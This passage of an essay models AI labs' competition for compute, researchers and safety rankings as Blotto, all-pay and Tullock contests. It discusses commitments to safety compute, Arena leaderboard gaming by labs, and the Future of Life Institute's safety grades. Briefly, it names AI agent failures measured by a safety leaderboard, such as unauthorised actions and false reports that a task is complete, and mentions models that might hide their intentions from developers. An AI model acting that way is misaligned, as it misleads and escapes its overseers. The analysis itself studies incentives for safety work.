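The promised compute also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grows, because the promise covers only compute secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If OpenAI had used 20% of those chips, about 20,600, continuously for safety, they would have made up 5% of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. If it had used 5% of the chips each year instead, the share at the end of 2025 would have been 0.3%.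 The real figures could be higher, since "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

More recent commitments have been about other things. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and board oversight. Gan notes that the accord reserves no compute for safety research. In a 2024 article that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of spending on AI research.

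Anthropic has offered to measure how it divides compute but has not committed to a fixed split. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report the split and let outside evaluators monitor the numbers, which Anthropic expects to shift if labs coordinate on slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will hold it back at signs of trouble. According to Gan, the registration statement says that Anthropic has delayed some releases to let its safety measures catch up. Outsiders can check a delay more easily than a share of compute, but a delay doesn't guarantee that safety research gets more chips. On Mowshowitz's reading of the statement, most of Anthropic's plans for slowing down depend on the rest of the industry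 joining in.

### Why a share is hard to check

An auditor and the lab would have to agree on what counts as compute, what period to measure, and which work counts as safety. The last is the hardest to settle, because a safety experiment and a capability experiment may look identical from outside, even though cloud companies can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. An experiment can also serve both purposes, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might reduce accidents and make the product more useful.

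Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system of disclosure:

1. The lab logs every use of its chips, including the type and number of chip-hours, who ran the work, and which code and data it used.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the work into categories. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety.
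3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. The safety share would be hard to measure even with a good audit because it is so small. Dean and Larsen think stronger measures could limit the error to about 6% when a lab has strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error limit is larger than the 4% that the example gives to research outside capabilities.

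Current accounts are much less detailed. Anthropic's registration statement says the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This is a sensible way to run a shared pool, but it gives an auditor little information about how the compute is divided.

Competition makes disclosure harder too. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab would have the same objection to disclosing how it uses its chips, since this would show rivals which research directions it considers promising.

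### What a reward for rank predicts

In the equal-budget Lotto equilibrium, a lab that moves 20% of its compute to unranked safety work gives up 20% of its reward. With five equal labs, its share of the total falls from 20% to 16%. The sacrifice looks smaller when measured in time. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, setting aside 20% puts the compute it has left to compete with about two months behind. If all five labs set aside 20%, each still earns a fifth of the reward.

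A lab rewarded only for rank would therefore break its promise and spend nothing on such work. It might still announce a share, because recruits, customers and politicians may reward the announcement and can't see the quarterly allocation. OpenAI's reported behaviour fits this prediction but could have other causes. Managers may have doubted the value of the research. Most of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence inside the company, though another source said the shortage had begun earlier.

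Anthropic's 6% doesn't fit the prediction of zero. Some of that work may help the company compete, for instance by making its models reliable enough for businesses to buy, and some may reflect concern about liability or its owners' convictions. Without a breakdown of the 6%, it is impossible to tell how much of the work Anthropic would still do if its payoff depended only on its rank.

A public ranking of safety shares would give labs a reason to compete on safety, but also a reason to relabel capability work as safety, which would raise their published shares without reallocating any compute. Dean and Larsen's strict definition would prevent much of this, but it would also give labs no credit for safety research that happens to make their models more capable.

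## When compute and researchers are useless apart

The Blotto calculations have treated each battlefield as a separate contest, linked to the others only by the budget. A lab that wins the hiring contest therefore collects its full reward even if it has no chips for the new researchers to use. In practice, a lab would gain very little from hiring researchers without the chips they need.

### The independence assumption

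In the Blotto game, a lab's expected payoff is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pⱼ is its chance of winning battlefield j and wⱼ is that battlefield's weight. The formula assumes that rewards add up, so winning the hiring contest is worth the same whether or not the lab also wins the contest for compute. It also assumes that pⱼ depends only on what the labs commit to battlefield j. Spending on compute can't help or hurt a lab anywhere else.

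Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, state when a player can treat each battlefield as a separate problem. Besides the two conditions above, the total cost must be the sum of separate costs for each battlefield. A fixed budget violates this condition, but charging each lab the shadow price of its budget restores it. The result that labs spend an average share w on a safety ranking depends on this fix and on the other two conditions, which are much less realistic for AI labs.

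### One prize for capability

Suppose a lab's capability equals the smaller of its compute and its researchers, and it buys both at the same price from a budget of 1. The most capable lab takes the whole reward, and tied labs share it. This example and the calculations based on it are illustrations and don't come from the published papers.

A lab that splits its budget evenly has a capability of 0.5, and every other split gives less. With 0.6 on compute and 0.4 on researchers, a third of the chips stand idle and capability is 0.4. Each of k labs can therefore guarantee itself at least 1/k of the reward by splitting evenly. Since the rewards add up to 1, each earns exactly 1/k in equilibrium. If any lab sometimes chose another split, a rival could earn more than 1/k by always splitting evenly, so the only equilibrium is for every lab to split evenly without randomising.

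A lab that spends a fraction s of its budget on safety can reach a capability of at most (1 − s)/2. If s is just 1%, its capability is at most 0.495, and it loses everything to rivals at 0.5. So no lab spends anything on safety. If compute, researchers and safety were instead three equally rewarded battlefields, as in the Blotto result, each lab would spend an average of a third of its budget on safety, but only because leading on safety would earn a separate reward.

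Even a separate reward for safety may not be enough to make labs spend on it. Suppose two labs compete on three battlefields, with compute and researchers worth 45% of the reward each and a safety ranking worth 10%. In the Blotto equilibrium, they spend an average of a tenth of their budgets on safety. If compute and researchers instead form a single capability prize worth 90%, that prize carries more than half of the reward, so both labs put their entire budgets into it and spend nothing on safety.

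Unequal budgets change this. A lab with a budget of 0.6 can reach a capability of at most 0.3. A rival with a budget of 1 needs just over 0.6 to beat it for certain, so it can spend almost 0.4 on safety without risking the prize. In the Blotto game with the same budgets, the richer lab loses about 3 percentage points of the reward if it moves even 0.1 out of the contest. A clear leader can therefore spend more on safety without losing reward when there is one prize than when there are many, provided it knows how far ahead it is.

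Among equal labs, a lab rewarded only for rank still spends nothing on unranked safety work, as in the Blotto model, but the proportional share and the randomising disappear. They return if compute and researchers are inputs to every contest rather than separate contests. If coding, business software and a safety ranking all need one researcher for every block of chips, a lab can count its budget in pairs of one researcher and one block of chips, and the original theorems apply to those pairs.

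### How far chips can replace researchers

Compute and researchers probably aren't as strictly tied together as in the example. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. At σ = 0 the two inputs are useless apart. Below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. The usual formula for research effort, from K units of compute and L researchers, is

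(aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ,

where a sets the importance of compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own development without more chips. They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and staff look like strong substitutes.

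However, experiments also got larger as models did. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, their estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which compute and researchers are strict complements.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. The higher estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards. When they calculate compute prices differently, it drops to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements.

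Later work has mostly chosen values of σ near 1 without measuring them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use σ = 1 as a baseline and estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also uses 1 and calls its parameters "basically educated guesses". It reports that the AI Futures Model, a more detailed forecast, has a median ρ of −0.15, or a σ of about 0.87. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers said the main limit on faster progress was how long experiments take to run, which suggests a low σ.

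The table applies each value to a lab that starts with two thirds of its research budget on compute and no spare researchers. The figures follow from the formula and aren't in the papers.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Research lost if a tenth of researchers move to safety | Research gained from twice the researchers | Researchers' share of the research budget if their pay doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
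| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Model | 3.5% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | Ho and Whitfill; METR | 3.5% | 26% | 33% |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, baseline | 3.4% | 30% | 14% |

In the contest with one prize, safety effort puts a lab behind at every value in the table, because a lab that moves 10% of both inputs to safety does 10% less research.

σ does change how labs react to a shortage. If the inputs are strong substitutes, a bidding war over researchers leads labs to buy chips instead, and researchers' share of the budget falls by more than half. If they are strict complements, chips can't replace researchers, so when pay doubles, a lab with a fixed research budget keeps three quarters of its researchers and spends half of the budget on them. Rising pay should then put much more pressure on safety teams.

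But strict complements can also let a lab do some safety work without slowing its capability research. A lab with 60 researchers and only enough chips to keep 50 busy could move ten to safety, as long as their work needed little compute. Safety research that runs large experiments would still slow the lab, because it would use chips that capability research needs. Gan's model has no separate term for researchers and assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, moving a tenth of research compute to safety slows capability research by about 5%.

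In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for researchers alone would show whether the first row of the table is roughly right, but would do little to distinguish between the other three.

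Labs can now use chips to do researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If this continues, a lab that wins the contest for compute will also win much of the contest for research labour. The two battlefields would become one, and safety teams that relied on AI agents would have to compete for the same chips.

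### Prizes that need a combination

Some rewards go only to a lab that wins several contests. Suppose a government gives a contract worth 60 to whichever of two labs leads on at least two of three rankings (coding, data analysis and safety).

Szentes and Rosenthal (2003) solved a game with this structure, known as the chopstick auction, in *Three-object two-bidder simultaneous auctions*. Two bidders make sealed offers for three identical objects, and each bidder needs two of them. Bidders pay only for the objects they win, but a bidder that wins just one pays for something it can't use. In equilibrium, each bidder picks a random point on the surface of a tetrahedron and uses its three coordinates as offers. At one corner, the bidder offers nothing for any object, and at each of the other three it offers the maximum for two objects and nothing for the third.

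So needing a combination of hires can make even ordinary hiring unpredictable. Two labs bidding for one researcher can each offer up to what the researcher is worth. But if they make simultaneous sealed offers for three research teams and each needs two, a rival can exploit any fixed set of offers. With a prize of 60, each lab's offer for each team is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30.

The version in which losers also pay is more relevant to rankings. Rescaling the offers and then squaring them gives its equilibrium. Each lab spends an average of 10 on each ranking, including safety, the same as if the three rankings were separate prizes worth 20 each. Total spending still equals the value of the prize, and both labs still expect zero profit.

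The average therefore stays the same, but the spread around it changes. With separate prizes, a lab has a 5% chance of spending less than a tenth of the average on safety. With the combined contract, the chance is 18%, because a lab can win the contract on coding and data analysis alone.

With fixed budgets, even the spread can stay the same. If two labs have equal budgets and spend all of them on three battlefields, neither can outspend the other everywhere. Apart from ties, one lab wins two battlefields and the other wins one, so a lab that maximises its chance of a majority behaves like one that maximises its number of wins. The three-battlefield Blotto equilibrium therefore applies unchanged. The argument fails with five battlefields, because a lab can win anywhere from one to four.

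A buyer could also set a minimum safety standard instead of ranking labs on safety. Suppose the single capability prize goes to the most capable lab among those that pass a safety test, and passing requires spending 0.1 of a budget. Every lab then spends exactly 0.1 on safety and 0.45 each on compute and researchers, because a lab that spent less on safety couldn't win and one that spent more would fall behind on capability. Unlike a ranking, the test directly fixes the amount of safety work, so a regulator who thought models had become more dangerous could raise the required amount.

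### Wins that carry over

The Blotto game ends after one round, but winning one contest may help a lab win the next. Klumpp and Polborn's *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (2005) studies this kind of momentum in American presidential primaries. In its simplest example, two candidates compete in three states, one after another, and whoever wins two takes a prize worth 1. A candidate's chance of winning a state equals their share of the spending there.

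If each candidate has won one state, the third decides who gets the prize, which is worth 1. Each spends 0.25 on it and expects a profit of 0.25. The second state matters more to whoever won the first. Winning it would give the leader the whole prize instead of an expected 0.25, a gain of 0.75. The other candidate would gain only the expected 0.25 from reaching a third contest. The leader therefore spends three times as much and wins the second state 75% of the time.

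In the example, the winner of the first state takes the prize 87.5% of the time. The first state attracts about half of all spending, although the three states count equally. Klumpp and Polborn cite a more extreme real case. In 1980, George Bush and Ronald Reagan spent about three quarters of their campaign budgets in states that voted before 31 March, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates.

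If model releases work the same way, labs will spend most heavily on early contests, which is when safety teams that need the same staff will have the most trouble getting them. Spending is no longer proportional to immediate reward. Total spending is lower than if all the contests took place at once (0.64 of the prize instead of 0.75 in the example), because the trailing candidate often nearly gives up.

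A win can also give a lab a larger budget. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop for a single company, in which better models bring in more money, which buys the chips and data for still better models. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Investors fund much of this kind of growth based on their expectations, so a lab's budget may grow before it earns anything from a win.

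In a simple case, labs still divide their budgets in proportion to each battlefield's weight, as in the Blotto result, but the weight has to include what a win is worth later. Suppose capability battlefields carry 90% of this year's reward and a safety ranking carries 10%. If every capability win also brings later benefits as large as the immediate reward, and a safety win brings none, safety's effective weight is 10 out of 190, so labs spend about 5% of their budgets on it instead of 10%. A reputation for safety that lasted for years would raise that share.

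A large enough lead on one battlefield can free resources for the others. In *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, Vu and Loiseau (2021) give players head starts on some battlefields, such as useful technology a company already owns. If one player's head start exceeds its rival's budget, neither commits anything to that battlefield, and they play the ordinary game on the rest. Suppose two equal labs compete for a market worth 40% of the reward and six smaller battlefields worth 10% each, one of which is a safety ranking. If one lab has such a head start in the large market, both labs raise their average spending on safety from a tenth of their budgets to a sixth.

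### Safety work that improves the product

Labs may also do safety work because it helps them compete elsewhere. OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) presents it as alignment work. OpenAI had people write and rank answers, then used these to train versions of the language model GPT-3 to give the kind of answer people preferred. Evaluators preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying the method to the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, though this leaves out the cost of staff and human feedback.

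A lab that cared only about its rank would still do reliability work if capability were useless without it. In the contest with one prize and no safety ranking, suppose customers can use only as much of a model's ability as they can rely on, so the value of the product is the smallest of compute, researchers and reliability work. The best plan is then to spend a third of the budget on each. If reliability work were separate from capability, the lab would spend nothing on it.

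A weaker link has a smaller effect. Suppose two labs compete for a capability ranking worth 90 and a safety ranking worth 10, and each lab's chance of winning a ranking is its share of the total effort there. Each lab puts 22.5 units of effort into capability and 2.5 into safety. If each unit of safety work also counts as half a unit of capability work, safety work helps a lab in both rankings, so each lab raises it to 5 and cuts direct capability work to 20.

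Total spending is still 25, and each lab still has an even chance of winning both rankings. *Interconnected Conflict* proves a more general result for Tullock contests in which effort on one battlefield also counts on neighbouring ones. The pattern of spillovers changes the division of spending, but not payoffs, total spending or the chances of winning. The division of spending is the part that matters for safety.

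This incentive covers only the safety work that customers notice. Customers can tell within minutes whether a model follows instructions, but they can't tell whether it would behave well in a rare emergency or hide its intentions from its developer. The Blotto model still predicts zero effort on those problems if labs aren't ranked on them and the work doesn't affect the product. Safety work that makes models more useful also makes the prize larger, and may speed up the race for it.

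Work on capability can also spill over into safety. Kovenock and Roberson analyse "infrastructure", which is spending that raises a player's strength on every battlefield at once. When this is cheaper than buying the same strength on each battlefield separately, a player uses it to reach the same level everywhere and adds targeted spending only where it wants more. For labs, training a larger general model is a close equivalent. If a larger model also did better on a safety ranking, for instance because it understood its instructions better, a lab could score respectably on safety with hardly any dedicated safety work.

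## Public leaderboards and safety grades

Whether labs face winner-take-all or Borda scoring depends on who ranks them and how customers and investors use the ranking. The most influential public ranking of AI models is Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to score and rank the models.

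### From votes to ranks

Arena calculates the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from pairwise results. On the usual scale, a model with score R_i beats a model with score R_j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a model rated 11 points above wins about 51.6%. The ratings adjust for the strength of each opponent. If every pair of models met equally often, the ratings would rank the models in the same order as their average share of wins.

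That is close to a Borda score, the fraction of rivals a lab beats. But under Borda scoring, a lab slightly ahead of a rival gets full credit for beating it, while on Arena, a slightly better model wins only slightly more than half the votes. This makes Arena more like a Tullock contest. If every doubling of effort, x, adds the same number of points to a model's score, the formula above becomes x_i^γ/(x_i^γ + x_j^γ), where a doubling is worth about 120γ points.

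Gradual scoring like this can remove the need to randomise. Suppose labs with equal fixed budgets compete on several leaderboards, one of which ranks safety, and each leaderboard pays a lab its weight, w, times the lab's average share of the votes. If every lab spends x on a leaderboard, a little more spending there adds to a lab's reward at the rate wγ/(4x). The rate is the same on every leaderboard only if spending is proportional to weight. When γ is at most 1, no lab gains by leaving this split, so every lab spends exactly w on safety. The average matches the Borda equilibrium, but no lab neglects safety. (This calculation and the others in this section that involve safety spending are extensions of the published models.)

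Customers and investors see a ranked list, however, and a lab that leads by 11 points can advertise the top-ranked model in the world. Arena's votes may therefore work roughly like Borda scoring while the resulting rewards go mainly to first place rather than being divided by vote share.

### What first place is worth

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a lab earns by coming first on Arena. The available evidence is about how hard labs try to get there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly the lead can change. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead back a day later. A lab can't develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

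This shows that labs want first place, but not how much they would pay for it. In an all-pay auction between equal bidders, total spending would reveal the value of the prize. But an extra test on Arena costs a lab very little because volunteers do the voting, so a lab might run dozens of tests even for a small prize.

Arena may reward a high rank by showing the model to visitors more often, and labs can learn from the prompts their models receive, according to Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

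They also fine-tuned a small model with and without Arena data. When Arena data made up 70% of the training examples, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% with no Arena data. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site. If it does, a high rank helps a lab keep its position.

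Other people use the ranking as a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, partly relied on Arena to decide which companies to grade in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It treated all top-ten places alike for this purpose, but kept the Chinese lab DeepSeek for one more edition when DeepSeek had no model in the top ten.

The wider market isn't strictly winner-take-all either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars from customers. Arena also runs separate leaderboards for text, images, search, web development and other uses, so several labs can come first at something. Labs probably earn a premium for first place and still earn a good deal for the next few places.

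### Rewards for each win and for the final standing

In the Blotto models, a lab earns a separate reward for each battlefield it wins. A lab might instead care only about its overall position, for example if customers buy from whichever company leads an index that combines many tests. *A Resource Allocation Tournament* (Nathaniel and Hassin, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward in a model of a sports league.

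Each of n players meets every other player once and divides one unit of resources among its n−1 matches. It chooses the split before the season, without knowing which opponent it will face in which match. The player that commits more to a match gets 1 point, and a draw gives each player half a point. Under the total-points rule, a player's payoff is its point total. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the player with the most points gets 1, split equally if players tie for the lead.

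When three players compete for points, every split is equally good. Suppose both opponents divide their resources 0.7 and 0.3 between their two matches. A player that splits evenly beats 0.3 and loses to 0.7, and is equally likely to face either in each match, so its expected score is 1 point. A player that splits 0.9 and 0.1 wins one match and loses the other, which also gives it 1 point.

With four or more players, no fixed split of the budget is a symmetric equilibrium. The players can instead use any strategy that spends the whole budget and makes every share from 0 to 2/(n−1) of it equally likely in each match. With four players, the share ranges from zero to two thirds, the same pattern as in the Borda equilibrium.

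The result changes when only the player who finishes first is rewarded. With three players, the unique symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to split evenly between their two matches. Suppose players A and B do this while C commits 0.6 to one match and 0.4 to the other. C beats one of them and loses to the other, and A and B draw. Whoever beat C finishes with 1.5 points, C has 1 and the remaining player has 0.5, so C always comes second and gets nothing. If C had also split evenly, it would still have scored 1 point, but all three would have tied and received a third of the reward each.

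An even split also does well against opponents who split unevenly. It earns half of the reward, on average, if one opponent does so, and five twelfths if both do. If both opponents used the same strategy and it was anything other than an even split, a player could therefore gain by splitting evenly, so no other symmetric equilibrium exists.

For four players, Nathaniel and Hassin had to search by computer. If three players use the same fixed split, the fourth can win at least 44% of the reward, compared with an equal share of 25%. Randomising as in the total-points game doesn't solve this, because the best reply to the strategy they tested still earns about 30%.

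Their algorithm considered 884 possible splits and repeatedly moved the players' strategy a little towards the best replies. It found a strategy against which a deviating player could win only about 25.4%, and a refined version reduced this to 25.2%. Players make larger commitments more often than smaller ones, up to a sharp cut-off. The average is still a third of the budget, so near-zero commitments to a match are less common than when points count. The search for five players gave a similar pattern.

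"Winner-take-all" describes two games with very different predictions. In one, first place on each battlefield has its own prize, so rivals' totals don't matter to a lab, and it can lose badly on some battlefields to win others. In the other, only the final standing earns a prize, so a lab also has to consider which rival gets the wins it gives up. In the three-player tournament, an uneven split gives one opponent the win that puts it in first place.

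The matches are only a loose analogy for competition between labs. A football team can rest its best players against one opponent and use them against the next, but a lab enters the same model against every rival on a leaderboard. The teams also fix their plans for the whole season in advance, while labs can react to each other's releases.

A combined index is a closer match. Suppose two equal labs compete on three tests, and the index awards 45 points for winning at coding, 45 for data analysis and 10 for safety. If customers reward labs in proportion to their points, each lab spends an average of a tenth of its budget on safety. If customers reward only the lab with the higher total, winning any two tests is enough, as with the government contract in the earlier example. The 10 points for safety then matter as much as the 45 for coding, so each lab spends an average of a third of its budget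 on safety.

Now suppose the index has three capability tests worth 30 points each and a safety test worth 10. One of the two labs must win at least two capability tests, which gives it at least 60 of the 100 points whatever happens on safety. Neither lab would spend anything on safety, even though it carries a tenth of the points. The designer of such an index therefore has to check whether the safety score can ever change which lab comes first.

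### How labs game a leaderboard

Rewarding rank also encourages labs to raise their scores without improving their models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site to identify unreleased models that labs were testing under false names.

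Meta privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none.

Private tests help a lab because it can try many variants and release only the highest-scoring one. Each variant's score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores usually overstates how good that variant is, even if all the variants are equally good. If the variants do differ, the lab also learns which one Arena's visitors like best.

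Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their paper gives two different results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary of the findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the detailed account. They also ran a small test on the live site, where two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

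Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the normal margin of error. It estimated that a lab that ran 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average. Luck therefore adds much less than the 50 or 100 points in the simulations.

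Real differences between variants are harder to dismiss, because new votes don't remove them. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help a lab find its best model. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response had ignored cherry-picking. If labs can test dozens of models and hide the scores of all but one, he wrote, Arena encourages them to game the system and hides useful information from everyone else.

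Willison has the better of this argument when visitors' preferences differ from what other customers need. Meta's first Llama 4 entry is an example. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had actually released. (Both sides had an interest in the wider dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, as the paper discloses.)

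The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. Arena had published rules for it in March 2024, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply Arena promised to state explicitly that every provider could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

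Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, and it publishes a list of retired models. A lab that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. In May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also began to correct for two biases in votes from a new type of battle, one of which favoured the answer on the left.

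The most important recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that Arena publish every private score. Arena still shares those scores only with the lab that ran the test, and labs can still test several variants. So although the new rules remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, labs can still benefit from choosing the variant that best suits visitors' tastes.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model people who compete on measured performance and conclude that a bigger reward for first place reduces gaming. Contestants can raise their scores through creative effort, which works better for more able people, or through routine work that anyone can do. Competition leads weaker contestants to do too much routine work, and Qiu and colleagues prove that concentrating rewards at the top draws out more creative effort.

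A study of nearly 1,500 scripts from machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle found that stronger contestants put in more creative effort than weaker ones but about the same amount of routine work. Labs may behave differently, since large companies such as Meta and Google did the most private testing on Arena, and such testing is closer to routine work than to creative effort.

### Grades for safety

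Labs could game a safety leaderboard in the same way, by testing many variants and releasing the one with the best safety score. Arena launched such a leaderboard, the Alignment Index, in October 2026. It uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, also publishes reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

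Different safety leaderboards may not be separate battlefields. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluates 24 frontier models on 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, and finds that one general factor explains much of the variation in their scores. If a single kind of training raises most safety scores, a lab can compete on all the leaderboards with little more effort than it would need for one.

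The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than models. For its fourth AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. It used public documents, safety benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Each area's score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

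| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

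The last column covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest area for the industry as a whole.

The experts graded each company against a fixed standard, so every company could in principle earn an A. The Index therefore differs from a Blotto battlefield, where one lab can win only if another loses. The Index becomes a contest for rank when readers look at the order of the companies instead of their grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported both grades and ranks, including Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

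The difference affects how evenly labs spend. Suppose five labs have plenty of money and a large customer has 10 to spend on encouraging safety. If the customer pays all 10 to the safest lab, the labs spend an average of 2 each in the all-pay equilibrium, but each has a 38% chance of spending less than 0.2. If the customer instead pays 2 to every lab that meets a standard costing slightly less than 2, total spending is almost the same and every lab meets the standard.

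Companies can also improve their grades without reducing risk. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in one of the six areas, so it would account for about a twenty-fourth of the overall score if the experts weighted the indicators equally, though they didn't have to. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the score, and one of its indicators is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

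There is little sign that better grades bring labs any reward. The Index attaches no payment or penalty to them. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, which suggests they care at least somewhat about how they look, but xAI didn't respond, for the first time since the Index began. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework. Several other companies also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the law explains these changes at least as well as the grades do.

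The behaviour of the four highest-graded companies in the Index also suggests that the grades have little influence. According to the institute, all four had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some said their decisions would now depend on what competitors did, as one would expect if falling behind hurts a lab more than a lower grade does.

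Caution can even cost a lab money. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work.

If no one rewards a better safety grade, the grade has zero weight in the Blotto game, and labs that care only about rank spend nothing to improve it. The actual weight is probably slightly above zero, because some recruits and customers may read the grades. Labs also spend money on safety for other reasons, so a low weight for the Index doesn't mean total safety effort is near zero.

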